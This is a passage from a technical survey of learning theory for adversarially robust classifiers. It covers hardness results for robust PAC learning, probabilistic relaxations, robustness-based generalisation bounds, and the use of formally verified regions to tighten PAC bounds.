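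Their simplest example has two possible targets, one that outputs the first bit of the input and one that outputs the second. In the training distribution these two bits are always equal, so the learner cannot tell from any sample which rule is the target. But flipping the first bit of any input gives a string on which the two rules disagree, and whatever the hypothesis outputs there is wrong for one of them. The hypothesis's robust risks under the two targets therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An ordinary PAC learner can choose either rule and make no errors, because the distribution never produces a string on which they disagree.

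This doesn't contradict the positive theorem of Montasser and colleagues, because under the original-label condition the training example's label fixes the answer throughout the ball. Under the own-label condition, the learner also needs the true labels of inputs that it may never see. In the two-bit example, both rules fail on every input under the original-label condition, since flipping the deciding bit always changes the answer. A learner that only has to match the best rule in the class then succeeds trivially.

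The difficulty doesn't depend on an artificial distribution. For monotone conjunctions on uniformly random strings, Gourdeau and colleagues find a threshold at about log N flips. Suppose the learner knows that the target is one of two conjunctions, each requiring 40 bits to be 1, with no bits in common. A random string satisfies each with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹², so a million examples will almost certainly all be labelled no. A hypothesis that always answers no has a tiny ordinary error.

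An attacker who can flip 20 bits can change more than half of all strings into ones that satisfy one conjunction but not the other. Any hypothesis therefore has a robust risk above 25% for at least one of the two targets. If the number of bits the attacker can flip grows faster than log N, no learner that uses polynomially many examples can robustly learn conjunctions of this kind.

Conjunctions can be robustly learned if the attacker's budget grows no faster than log N. This holds for the uniform distribution and, more generally, for any distribution in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. Under such a distribution, the learner sees enough positive examples to identify a short conjunction, and if the conjunction is long, the attacker cannot make most strings satisfy it within the budget.

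Learning is much easier when the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels. To learn a monotone conjunction, it starts with the string of all ones, which satisfies every such conjunction, and in each query sets a single bit to 0. The label becomes negative exactly when the target requires that bit, so N queries identify the target and give a robust risk of zero. The negative results for random examples therefore need not apply where people can label new images on request.

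Computation is a separate obstacle under both conditions. Any rule that is hard to learn can be turned into an example by repeating each input bit 2k + 1 times and adding the correct label as one final bit. An ordinary learner can just read the last bit. An attacker with k flips can change that bit but not the majority in any block of copies, so a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem. The data required may still be modest, on the order of (ln|H| + ln(1/β))/α examples for a finite class. Secure encryption would supply suitable hard rules, as it did for Valiant.

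### Relaxing the worst case

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose training classifiers to be robust to most perturbations instead of all of them. An input counts as a failure only if the classifier is wrong on more than a share t of the ball around it. The cumulative robustness curve is based on the same condition.

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, show that this does not remove the need for improper learners, even though a single flawed point no longer matters. They modify the construction with hidden flaws so that every hypothesis is wrong on the same share t of each ball. A hypothesis that should fail at a point is also wrong on a small extra region of that ball, which takes it over the limit. The VC dimension is still at most 1, and proper learners still fail for some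 distributions.

The trouble comes from the jump at t, where a tiny region determines whether the loss is 0 or 1. Raman and colleagues prove that if the loss instead changes gradually with the failing share, a proper learner that minimises the average loss on the sample works for every class of finite VC dimension. For instance, the loss could be 0 up to a failing share of 1%, then rise steadily to 1 at 2%. Their proof bounds how closely the losses of the class can fit random noise. When the loss is gradual, these losses can't fit noise much better than the hypotheses themselves can.

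In bounds of this type, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the loss's slope, so a loss that rises from 0 to 1 between 1% and 2% may need 10,000 times as many examples as one that rises evenly from 0% to 100%. A steeper loss is closer to the original condition, but it gives a weaker guarantee for the same number of examples.

Another relaxation still measures the learner's worst-case risk at radius r, but compares it with the best that H can achieve at a slightly larger radius. Raman and colleagues cite work by Ashtiani, Bhattacharjee and others showing that this relaxation can greatly reduce the known sample requirements and, under some assumptions, allow proper learning.

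### Inferring low test error from robustness

Some theorems run in the opposite direction and use robustness to bound the ordinary error on new inputs. Xu and Mannor introduced the approach in *Robustness and Generalization* (2010). They divide the space of labelled inputs into K regions and suppose that, within any region that contains a training example, the loss of the trained classifier never differs from the loss on that example by more than ε. With probability at least 1 − β, for n training examples and a loss between 0 and 1,

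true loss ≤ training loss + ε + √((2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(1/β))/n).

The bound limits the gap between training and test loss, so the test loss can still be high when the gap is small. For example, a classifier that labels every input "cat" is perfectly robust to perturbations but performs equally badly on training and test data.

The number of regions is a problem for images, because splitting the range of each of 784 pixels in two already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ regions. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues later replaced the last term with one that depends mainly on the number of regions containing training examples. The table shows their term at 95% confidence for the case where every region contains a training example.

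| Regions | MNIST, 60,000 training images | ImageNet, 1.28 million training images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 31 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | over 100 points | 24 points |
| 10,000 | over 100 points | 97 points |

A useful bound therefore needs a few large regions, but verifiers prove robustness only in small ones. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST test image contains no other test image. With regions of that size, there are as many occupied regions as images, so the term exceeds 100 points for any sample size.

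*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) identifies a different drawback of large regions. Because ε is the largest difference in any occupied region, a single region with both a right and a wrong answer can make it 1. If the classes overlap, as when some handwritten digits could be either a 4 or a 9, the bound can therefore be useless even for the best possible classifier.

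Than and colleagues replace the maximum with an average, weighted by the share of training examples in each region. If the regions with mixed answers contain 2% of the examples, the robustness term falls from 100 points to at most 2. A second version also averages within each region. They report that two of their bounds are often non-vacuous, meaning below 100%, for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

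These bounds are hard to evaluate. The version that uses the worst case per region requires a proof that covers every labelled input in each large region. The version that uses averages is nearly circular. If the classifier makes no training errors, the average difference in loss within a region is the error rate on new inputs there, and the weighted sum over all regions is close to the true error. Anyone with enough labelled data to estimate that sum could estimate the test error directly.

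### Adding verified regions to a PAC bound

In *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, Walker and Lomuscio (2024) consider a fixed network and a region Δ in which a verifier has proved that the network makes no errors. They argue that if an input falls in Δ with probability p, the margin that Hoeffding's inequality adds to the test error can shrink. For 1,000 test inputs at 95% confidence, their formula reduces the margin from 3.9 percentage points at p = 0 to 3.2 at p = 0.5 and 2.7 at p = 1. The reduction is never much larger than the one from doubling the sample. They acknowledge that the formula is not optimal at p = 1, where the true error is zero.

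The proof also mistakenly leaves out the inputs in Δ when it adds up the differences between the true error and the loss on each test input. Each input in Δ contributes the true error, not zero. Suppose p = 0.5 and the network is wrong on every input outside Δ. For β = 10⁻⁶ and a large sample, the bound then fails with a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁶. At β = 5%, the bound still holds in this example.

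If p is known to be 0.9, a simpler way to use the verified region is to test only inputs outside Δ. After 299 correct answers, the error rate there is at most 1% with 95% confidence, so the overall error rate is at most 0.1%. Without the region, the same bound would take 2,995 correct answers.

Walker and Lomuscio assume that p is known and leave estimating it to later work. For images, p is likely to be tiny. Suppose a verifier certified the balls of radius 0.1 around half of the MNIST test images. None of the other 5,000 images would lie in any of these balls, so with 95% confidence the verified region Δ would have a probability below 0.06%. It would then have almost no effect on the bound.

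*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) tests newer bounds on MNIST, ImageNet and classification heads for language models. In its experiments on synthetic data, an earlier data-dependent bound used for comparison was consistently smaller than the gap it was supposed to limit. A smaller bound is therefore better only if it is valid.

### Applying the theorems to one trained network

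The positive learning theorems apply to a network only if it was produced by the procedure they describe. For example, Cullina and colleagues' bound applies to the hypothesis with the fewest robust failures on the sample. Adversarial training may not find that hypothesis, because it replaces the count of failures with a smoother loss and searches for perturbations with an attack that may miss some. Cullina and colleagues also left the adversarial VC dimension of neural networks for future work.

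Even for ordinary error, a bound that covers every setting of a large network's weights gives no useful guarantee. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, describe recent work that obtains non-vacuous bounds by considering only the part of the parameter space that training visits. Other non-vacuous results come from PAC-Bayes theory, which usually bounds the average error over a random distribution of networks. Than and colleagues point out that bounding this average reveals little about one particular network.

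The negative theorems show that a learner must fail for some classes and distributions. They don't imply that it fails on handwritten digits, or that a given trained network isn't robust. A class that is hard to learn can still contain a robust classifier, and the sampling test can certify one found by any method.
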